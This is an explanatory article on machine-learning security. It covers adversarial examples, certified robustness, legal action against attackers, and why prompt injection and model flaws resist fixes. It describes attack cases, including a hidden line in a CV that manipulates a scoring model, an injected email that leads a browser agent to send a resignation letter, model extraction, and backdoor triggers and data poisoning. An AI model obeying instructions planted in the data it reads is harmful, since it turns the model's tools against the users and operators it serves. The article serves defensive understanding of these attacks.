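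Better numbers come from a case that didn't involve an AI model. In December 2023 Microsoft seized websites on which a group called Storm-1152 sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft saw sign-ups fall by about 60%, roughly the share it had been identifying as abusive. The group then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024. A seizure can evidently remove a lot of abuse for a while, and the attackers have to spend money and time replacing what they lost.

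The law can bind attackers only if someone can identify them and a court can reach them. Anthropic says it used network addresses and other technical records to trace the extraction campaigns with high confidence, in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. In response, it announced better detection, tighter access, information sharing with other companies and changes to make Claude's answers less useful for copying, but no lawsuit. Ding, by contrast, worked for an American company and stood trial in California.

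For defendants abroad, the location of computers can matter more than the location of people. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over Storm-2139 partly because the group used ".org" and ".net" addresses, whose registries operate from Reston, Virginia. Even if a court cannot imprison someone in Iran, it can take away a website that depends on American companies. An attacker who avoids such companies loses some convenience but becomes much harder to disrupt.

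### How much of this is peculiar to machine learning?

Most of the legal imbalance between attackers and defenders also exists for conventional software. Criminals stole passwords, opened false accounts and recruited insiders long before anyone attacked a language model. Security researchers who studied conventional software also received legal threats, and the policies and reporting programmes that now protect many of them took years to win. Hosted software of any kind poses the same problem of access, because an outsider can test it only on the owner's machines and with the owner's permission.

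The difference is that some attacks on models require little lawbreaking. Anti-hacking law developed around unauthorised entry, a test that separates intruders from customers fairly well. It works less well when a customer can extract a model or jailbreak it through the same text box that everyone else uses. Competitors can lawfully imitate conventional software too, but they normally have to write the imitation themselves, whereas in model extraction the original model's outputs are used to train the copy.

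Attackers are also easiest to identify from the conventional parts of an attack. Microsoft and Anthropic traced them through keys, payments and network addresses. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, or plants poisoned text on a public website for a developer to collect months later, may leave the model's owner none of these traces. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged engineers to make attacks on machine-learning systems easier to investigate by building in suitable logs, and alerts for when an attack seems to be under way. Without such records, a victim may be unable to prove in court that an attack took place, let alone who carried it out.

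## Why can no one test every input that might make a model fail?

A picture in CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has three colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. Even if a tester considers only small changes to one photograph, moving each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ versions, or about $10^{3780}$, which is more than any computer will ever be able to test. A tester can instead try some of the versions, search for the worst one, or prove something about all of them at once.

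A proof needs an exact claim. Researchers use the one behind the certificates described earlier, and call a model *robust* at an input $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Robustness is hard to test because the definition covers every small change to an input. Even after a million changes leave the answer alone, another could alter it and disprove robustness. The definition also applies to one input at a time, so a result for one photograph does not carry over to the next. It does not cover attackers who make larger changes, such as the boxing pirate.

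### Why random testing misses the worst change

A simple model shows how far random testing can mislead. Suppose the model takes 10,000 input values, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. One picture has a score of 0.5, and an attacker may change each of its input values by at most 0.01.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5. The model then no longer detects a stop sign.

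A tester without that plan might flip a coin for each input and move it up or down by the same 0.01. Most of these pushes cancel out, so the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, a hundredth of the attacker's movement. To change the answer, the movement would have to be fifty times its typical size. The chance of that is below one in $10^{500}$, so the tester would almost certainly find no failures even after running the experiment for the rest of the century.

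For a linear model with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon \sum |w_i|$, and a random one typically moves it by $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. When the weights are equal in size, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so the gap widens as the number of input values grows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, describes the same pattern in deep networks, although they are not linear. Harmful changes take fairly little computation to find, but testers rarely meet one by chance unless the changes are large.

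Nobody needs to test the linear model on every altered input, because a simple formula gives the size of change it can withstand. Dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights gives $0.5 / 100 = 0.005$, so no change of less than 0.005 per input can flip the answer. A deep network has no such simple formula, because its many layers apply nonlinear functions as well as weighted sums.

### Training against the worst change

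Developers can try to build robustness in during training, by adding an imaginary attacker to each example in the training formula given earlier:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the training picture $x_i$, and the other symbols are as before. The inner $\max$ picks the allowed change that causes the largest error for each picture, and the outer $\min$ picks the parameters that make the total of these errors smallest. In practice, a computer attacks each training picture, adjusts the parameters to do better on the attacked version, and repeats this many times. Researchers call this method *adversarial training*.

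Adversarial training relies on finding the most harmful change to each input, but the computer can only approximate it. If the search misses a more harmful change, the error it reports is too low. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case error and provides no guarantee. Testing the finished model by attacking it can underestimate the error for the same reason.

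Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured how close quick searches come to finding the smallest change to a picture that fools a network. They compared seven quick methods with a slow solver that can find the exact answer, using networks with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The quick methods' best result was on average only 2% to 5% larger than the true smallest change, which is encouraging for testers, at least on small networks. But the experiment used about 45,000 processor-core hours, and the solver still failed to reach an exact answer for 12% of the pictures in one dataset and 16% in the other. Leading image models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, so nobody can check the quick methods against exact answers on those models.

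A poor choice of attack software can also make a test misleading. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, though both versions were supposed to be the same algorithm. A team that used the weaker version could have believed its model was much more robust than it was. Many published defences have failed against more competent attacks.

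### Is defending harder than attacking in principle?

Marro and Lombardi also proved a theorem about how hard the two jobs are. It uses two classes from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. One example is "Does any allowed change to this picture fool this network?", since anyone given the change can run the network and see. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most mathematicians doubt that one exists. Marro and Lombardi showed that attacking the networks they studied is NP-hard.

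The defender asks whether there are parameters for which no allowed change fools the network. Even a promising set of parameters is hard to check, because one must rule out every allowed change. In chess, it is similarly harder to find a move that works against every reply than to find a legal move. Questions of this form belong to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$ (read "Sigma-2-P"), which contains the problems that the methods of NP could solve with the help of an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust parameters is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, even when the network has to be robust on only one picture.

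The proof covers ReLU networks, a common kind built from additions, multiplications by constants and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result extends to broader kinds of classifier. The proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital pictures do, and that the problem limits which parameters are valid. Without that limit, a network that gives every picture the same label would count as a solution. The claim that defending is *strictly* harder also relies on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that complexity classes such as NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ are different.

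The theorem concerns only the worst case. Marro and Lombardi built networks that encode logical formulas, so that fooling the network amounts to solving the formula, but they did not examine how often training produces similar networks. Attacking is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet Lohn's program took about a second to make a classifier label a photo of Healy Hall as a triceratops. Since worst-case hardness does so little to stop attackers, it does not by itself show that defense is hopeless.

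Marro and Lombardi accept this limit but conjecture that the gap also exists in practice. Logic puzzles of the "for every reply" kind are much harder to solve in practice than plain ones, and trained networks can represent very complicated functions. Marro and Lombardi also list other advantages for the attacker that nobody has yet proved formally. For example, an attacker can concentrate on one input at a time, while a defender has to protect many without ruining the model's ordinary accuracy.

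The theorem is about training, and defenders can get around it by checking inputs as they arrive. A proof-of-concept system does this by attacking every incoming picture itself. If it finds a picture within distance $\epsilon$ that the model answers differently, it flags the incoming picture for a person or a slower model. An attacker who moves a picture by less than $\epsilon$ gets caught, because the original, with its different answer, is still within $\epsilon$ of the doctored version. To beat the check, the attacker must make a larger change that lands somewhere stable, which is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard in the worst case. This is harder than the defender's problem, but the defender must still solve an NP-hard problem for every picture, including unaltered ones. The system also flags unaltered pictures wherever the model is fragile, and would flag everything if the model were fragile enough.

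### A guarantee from noise

Certified robustness avoids the search. The most widely applicable method, *randomised smoothing*, works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ sets its strength.

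Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and suppose that a single runner-up gets the rest, $1-p$. The answer then cannot change as long as the attacker stays within the radius

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. For $p = 0.99$ it is about 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is about $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. The radius holds because moving the picture a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The bell curve determines how far the cloud must move before the runner-up could become as common as the top label, however the classifier behaves.

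Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, this shows only that $p$ is at least about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 1.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Stronger noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even though the team uses an image-generating model to clean each copy before classifying it. Doubling the noise cut their accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 79% to 68%.

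A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to a picture. Smoothing measures a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is outside the guarantee. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a distance of 1.16 changes each value by less than 1/255. The guarantee also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, and, like any certificate, it covers wrong answers as well as right ones.

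The other leading approach limits how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. If the designers know a number $K$, called a *Lipschitz constant*, such that the scores never change more than $K$ times as fast as the input, they can divide the gap between the top two scores by $\sqrt{2}\,K$ and get a certified radius after running the network once. A large gap alone is poor evidence that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. The network with the limit had a certified radius of about 0.24.

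Limits on how fast a network's output can change are difficult to combine with attention, the central mechanism in large language models, because attention's output can change arbitrarily fast. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has used such limits to certify an attention-based network at radii comparable to those of older image networks. Some researchers have certified text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but those guarantees don't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

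### How good are the best results?

*Empirical* and *certified* scores are easy to confuse. The empirical score is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks, so a better attack could lower it. The certified score counts only the pictures that the model labels correctly and for which there is a guarantee that no change within the stated limit will alter the label.

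*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the empirical scores of 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The newest model dates from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind the field. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best deterministic certificates, using networks of up to two billion parameters that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. Hedayatnia and colleagues have higher certified scores on ImageNet, but their certificates rely on sampling and so have a small chance of being wrong.

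| Source | Pictures | Allowed change | Correct when unaltered | Correct within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunzel, empirical | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Bunzel, empirical | ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, certified | CIFAR-10 | total distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, certified | CIFAR-10 | total distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
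| Hu and colleagues, certified | ImageNet | total distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, certified | ImageNet | total distance 1 | 79% | 64% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, certified | ImageNet | total distance 2 | 68% | 40% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a limit per value and a limit on total distance allow very different changes. The certified 81.7% applies to a much smaller set of changes than the empirical 75.3%. At the same limit of 8 steps per value on CIFAR-10, the certified methods mentioned earlier reached only 36% and 40%. Part of the gap between 40% and 75% comes from using different models, and part comes from pictures on which no attack has succeeded but nobody has proved that none can. The certified 64% from Hedayatnia and colleagues is based on only 100 ImageNet pictures, so chance alone could shift it by about nine points either way.

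All these models lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. The best conventional classifiers in Bunzel's comparison labelled 99.5% of CIFAR-10 and 91% of ImageNet correctly, and none of the 186 robust models matched them. Some of that difference arises because some robust models use older or smaller designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with conventional ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the limit. For about half the models, he had to use a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

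More computing power makes models more robust, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% empirical robustness after training on 300 million artificial images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that robustness would level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and a better method could make it irrelevant. But even this estimate covers only thumbnail-sized photographs in ten categories, with changes that most people would overlook.

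### Ordinary programs cannot be fully tested either

Conventional software often has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, too. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has $2^{128}$. In theory the problem looks even worse, because Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

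A neural network of the kind discussed here is easier to check than an arbitrary program, because it always finishes and accepts a finite number of digital inputs. A computer could in principle determine whether it is robust at a given picture. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, so the case against machine learning should not rest on mathematical undecidability.

Conventional programs and machine-learning models differ in what there is to prove about them. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, a program that sorts a list has a one-sentence specification: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A programmer can go through the code step by step and prove that it does this for lists of every length, including those no tester will ever try.

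The task "recognise a stop sign" has no specification of that kind. A rule that requires eight red sides fails on a sign that is faded, half covered in snow or behind a branch, and it may accept a photograph of a sign on the side of a bus. People can judge almost any picture, but they cannot write down the rule they use. Robustness is a substitute that can be stated mathematically. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the true answer while it is running, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

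Their tutorial also contains an example of the contrast. The program that calculates certificates is ordinary software with a clear specification, which is never to report a radius larger than the true one. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote such a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved it correct. In the process, they found exploitable errors in an existing program for the same job. In one demonstration, that program certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified limit fooled the model more often than the certificates allowed. The mathematics behind certificates assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Programmers can find and correct such mistakes because they know what the program should have done.

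This contrast with conventional software has limits. Most commercial software also comes without a proof, and the lack of a specification comes more from the task than from the learning. A hand-written program for recognising stop signs would be just as hard to specify as a learned one. But if a network controls a valve, engineers can specify that it must never open the valve above a certain pressure, and they can try to prove that it won't. Still, developers use machine learning mostly for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, so they usually have no specification for the learned models they depend on.

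## Why can a language model not reliably separate instructions from data?

Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author. Its database accepts commands in a language called SQL, and the website's program writes each command by joining its own words to whatever the reader typed:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '` + typed text + `'`

A search for Orwell works, but a search for O'Brien fails because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to run the letters after it as part of the command. An attacker can replace those letters with a working command, and may then be able to read or change the whole database. This attack is called *SQL injection*, and it works because the database runs user-supplied data as an instruction.

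Programmers prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`, and the database works out what the command will do. The program sends the typed text separately, and that text can only fill the gap. The database then looks for the seven characters of O'Brien in the author column, and it would look for the text of an attacker's command in the same way instead of running it.

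This fix works for every input, including ones nobody has thought of, without anyone having to recognise an attack. Even so, programmers were slow to adopt it. In an NCSC post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, well over a decade after they were first described. They are now rare on websites.

### The same steps with a CV

The recruitment system in David C's post also joins the recruiter's instruction to score the CV with the CV itself, which contains the candidate's hidden line.

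Software cuts the joined text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that turns it into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A standard model has one such table, so "approve" gets the same numbers whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. The attention mechanism then mixes information from all the tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that mixture into two parts. Slightly simplified, the result at the point where the model produces its answer is

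$$h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j v_j$$

where $T$ is the set of positions holding the recruiter's trusted text, $U$ the positions holding the CV, $v_j$ the information from token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ the weight it receives. Both sums work in the same way, and nothing in the arithmetic lets the second one carry facts but not orders. Forcing it to zero would stop the injection, but the model could then no longer read the CV.

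Training teaches models to give a developer's instructions more weight than a stranger's, and they often do, but this is a learned tendency, not a boundary that the program enforces. David C writes that the model only ever predicts a "next token".

A parameterised query for CVs would also need a rule for how a CV may affect the score, and nobody knows how to write one. The SQL command fixes how the typed name may affect the result, because the database only checks whether the name matches an author. The recruiter wants the candidate's experience to affect the score, but not a sentence in the CV addressed to the software. Sometimes a user wants an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, for example when asking it to do whatever the landlord's email requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists a precise, formal definition of separating instructions from data among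 the open research questions.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

Security engineers call a privileged program a *confused deputy* when someone with fewer rights gets it to use its privileges on their behalf. For example, an office print service that can open every file on the network might print the payroll file for an employee who is not allowed to open it. The usual fix is to make the service check the rights of whoever sent the request.

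David C recommends thinking of prompt injection in this way rather than as a form of code injection. The candidate cannot shortlist anyone, but the recruitment system can, and the hidden line lets the candidate use that power. The print service's fix doesn't work here because it relies on each request arriving with a record of who sent it. The model receives a single sequence containing text from both the recruiter and the candidate, and it cannot reliably tell which of them made a request. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". If such a model can call tools, he warns, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to those tools.

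He is more cautious about whether this will last. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and later says there is "a good chance" of this. He bases this judgment on how current models work and does not claim to have proved it.

### Remedies inside the model

Developers have tried to get models to separate instructions from data by marking the data, training the model to rank its sources, and detecting suspicious text. A later section reports how these defences perform against attackers who adapt to them.

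A program can mark untrusted text by wrapping the CV in labels, or by *spotlighting*, which alters the text to look different from instructions, for instance by putting an unusual character between its words. David C agrees that such techniques make injection harder. But labels are themselves text, and Pant and colleagues point out that if an attacker includes the same labels in a document, their embeddings are exactly the same as those of the real ones. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a defence called Polymorphic Prompt Assembly, which keeps changing the separators to make them hard to predict. Marking changes only the prompt, however, so even a marker that nobody can forge works only if the model has learned to use it to tell data from instructions.

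Developers can train a model on conflicting instructions so that it favours the more trusted source, an approach called an *instruction hierarchy*. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a version that ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second and anything from a tool last. The model must still recognise a sentence in a web page as an instruction before it can rank it low. A stricter method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only instructions in the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that the retraining and interface changes this requires may be difficult for a company that only rents access to someone else's model.

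Developers can also train a model on attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that acts as an automated attacker and learns from its successes and failures against the company's browser agent. The attacker tries each attack in a simulator, examines how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack before finalizing it. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

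OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against such attacks and has already released one to all Atlas users. The attacker OpenAI uses to find them has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose. But like adversarial training on images, this method covers only the attacks that the search finds.

Detection screens the model's input without changing the model. A list of forbidden phrases is nearly useless because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase in endless ways. A second model can judge meaning, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* suggests that an attacker who can trick one model may also be able to trick the one guarding it. A detector can also be too strict, and might reject the CV of a security consultant who describes her work on prompt injection.

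### What developers and standards bodies say now

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams and social engineering, which still work even though they are well known. It said that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging", though it did not call them impossible. It also expected to reduce the risk substantially over time. OpenAI sells the affected product, so the admission goes against its interest, but it also prepares customers for future failures.

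The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* called it "unclear" whether any foolproof prevention exists, and attributed this to the randomness in how models work. That explanation seems incomplete. A developer can switch off the random choice between possible next tokens so that the model gives the same answer to the same CV every time, but the hidden line may still determine that answer.

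By June 2026 the emphasis had moved to architecture. According to OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a model treats the developer's prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream, with no reliable way to mark some of it as commands and the rest as data. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. He did not rule out a solution, since his advice was meant to apply until models and the software running them can strictly enforce separate privileges.

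OWASP's 2026 list of the top risks for language-model applications, published that August, ranked prompt injection first for the third time. The ranking came from practitioners' votes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks if the model is fooled. When OWASP (2026) announced the list again in September, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, also advised assuming that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled".

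These statements agree, but they are not independent findings, because they mostly repeat one explanation, that instructions and data arrive in the same sequence of tokens, and describe the experience of people who have tried to work around it.

### Has anyone proved "never"?

Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, claim a proof for models that process trusted and untrusted text together. They ask for less than perfect obedience. A model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how the attacker encodes it. Write $s$ for the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ for two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and $C$ for the decision. The requirement is

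$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; C(s, u) = C(s, u')$$

A meaningless string that turns a refusal into compliance violates it, and researchers had already found such strings for several models.

The argument begins with whether a model can tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector makes errors at a rate of

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is 0 when the model's internal numbers for the two kinds of text follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. With $TV = 0.9$, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5% of the time. Single words certainly overlap. Depending on the model family, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

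Later layers, however, combine each word with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that instructions and data overlap there. They measured how far apart the two were inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found partial separation that peaked in the early-middle layers. But their measure can give moderate values even for two sets that never overlap, so the result doesn't show whether instructions and data do.

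The rest of the argument resembles the problem of testing pictures. Training covers a finite number of wordings and an attacker can choose from infinitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on the others. This does not prove Pant and colleagues' conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible, because a model could handle every remaining wording correctly even though nobody had checked, just as an untested program can be free of bugs. In their experiment, two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, and only the length and phrasing of the answers changed.

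So the paper gives a good reason not to treat training results as a guarantee, but "never" is still a judgement. The paper's comparison with older software is also a reason to be less pessimistic. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and for a long time attackers could exploit a flaw called a buffer overflow to make a computer run their data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain the problem with layers of fixes, including hardware that blocks data from running as code and programming languages that prevent the flaw.

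### Models that keep the two kinds of text apart

The proof does not apply to architectures that enforce separation, and Pant and colleagues name *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) as an early example. *ASIDE* gives every token two possible embeddings. Instructions use the ordinary embedding, while data uses a version rotated by 90 degrees, in which each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The surrounding software decides which text counts as data, for example by labelling all incoming email as data, so nothing an attacker types can change the label.

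Zverev and colleagues applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks. The comparison models were trained the same way, but with markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. The table gives average attack success rates on four tests with instructions planted in data.

| Test | Ordinary embeddings | Separate embeddings |
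|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The improvement varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the in-distribution StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rotation does seem to cause the improvement, because the model followed planted instructions almost twice as often when the team gave those instructions the embeddings of real ones.

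The team also trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using a model's internal activations. With rotated embeddings, the classifier was 100% accurate from the start, yet many attacks still worked. Even when a model's activations distinguish instructions from data, the model must still learn from examples never to obey the data. The tests used small models answering single requests, so larger models, or rotation combined with training against attacks, might do better. Rotation alone should not be expected to protect as reliably as a parameterised query does.

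Stricter designs could stop untrusted text from influencing certain decisions at all. That would suit an agent whose choice of tool never needs to depend on an email, but the CV scorer has to let untrusted text influence its decision. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can mislead an agent that follows only its user's instructions. If the user asks it to pay an invoice on which a thief has changed the account number, the agent can send the money to the thief while following the user's request.

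## Why can a flaw in a model not be patched like a software bug?

Suppose a reader discovers that the library website's search page runs typed text as a database command. She reports this to the company that wrote the software and gives it time to respond before telling anyone else. The company confirms the fault and obtains an identifier for it from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public programme that numbers known vulnerabilities. The company also rates the fault's severity on a standard scale, so libraries know how urgently to act.

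A programmer finds the line that joins the typed text to the command and replaces it with a parameterised query. He then writes a *regression test*, a small program that repeats the harmful search and checks that the database treats it as an author's name. The test runs whenever anyone changes the code, so the fault cannot return unnoticed. The company releases the new version as an update.

### The same stages for a model

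If a recruiter reports that a hidden line in a CV raised the candidate's score, the company that supplies the scoring model must first decide what counts as a flaw. No written rule separates persuasion from manipulation. A line addressed to the software looks like an attack, but candidates also copy phrases from the job advertisement because they expect software to read their CVs.

Musser and colleagues reported four differences from conventional software after a July 2022 workshop organised by Stanford and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). There is uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability, vulnerabilities come from the training data and training algorithm together, repair may require retraining, and a vulnerability can vary between versions of a model. The company with the CV scorer could run into all four.

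An identifier is useful when it applies to a known set of versions. But the company may retrain its model every week on new CVs, or customers may have *fine-tuned* their copies (trained them further on their own hiring records). The hidden line might work on last week's model but not this week's, or only on one customer's copy. A remedy developed for one copy may also fail on another.

A company that finds a flaw in its CV-scoring model cannot trace it to a line of code, and nobody can say which of the model's billions of parameters to change. The company can add examples and retrain the model, but it may not know whether the flaw is gone until training finishes. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive or infeasible and may make the model worse at its ordinary work, which here is scoring honest CVs.

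Even a flaw in ordinary code can require retraining the model. Most machine-learning libraries include functions that prepare pictures for a model, and Musser and colleagues report that the default functions are vulnerable to evasion attacks. A programmer can easily switch to a safer function, but a model trained on pictures prepared one way does not work well on pictures prepared differently, so the switch may require substantial retraining.

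The workshop's participants wanted to keep the existing system of CVE identifiers, severity scores and coordinated disclosure, which they thought was probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. They expected the change to come in repair, with more organisations leaving a model online despite a known vulnerability and trying to limit the harm. These were expert judgements, made when most known attacks on models had taken place in research settings.

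### Why training on one attack can miss the next

The company can add the reported line to its regression tests, but passing the test says little about other wordings. A very simple model shows why. Let $w$ be a list of weights, one for each word in the dictionary, and let $a$ be a list with a 1 for each word that appears in the reported line and a 0 for every other word. The model obeys a line if the sum of its words' weights, $w \cdot a$, is high enough. One training step to make it less obedient to this line lowers the weight of each word in it by a small amount $\eta$:

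$$w' = w - \eta a$$

For any other line $b$, the score becomes

$$w' \cdot b = w \cdot b - \eta\,(a \cdot b)$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the number of different words the two lines share. Suppose the reported line has ten different words and $\eta = 0.1$. Its score falls by 1. A reworded attack that shares two words with it falls by only 0.2, and one that shares none is unaffected. Meanwhile, a legitimate instruction from the recruiter that shares six words falls by 0.6, so the model may start to ignore it. The same step can therefore miss a new attack and damage ordinary performance.

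Large language models generalise much better than this because they respond to meaning as well as to particular words, so training on one attack often helps against paraphrases. But training also determines which lines the model treats as similar, and nobody can list them all in advance, whereas the parameterised query covers every typed name.

Hidden triggers cause the same difficulty. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a defender can block a backdoor trigger that is a single word. But if the trigger is a writing style or a type of sentence, the attacker can produce a new example for every one the defender blocks, so the defender has to work out the rule that the model learned.

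### A flaw planted before the model exists

Data poisoning is the hardest flaw to repair because the attacker corrupts the data before training starts. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so bigger training sets appeared to offer some protection.

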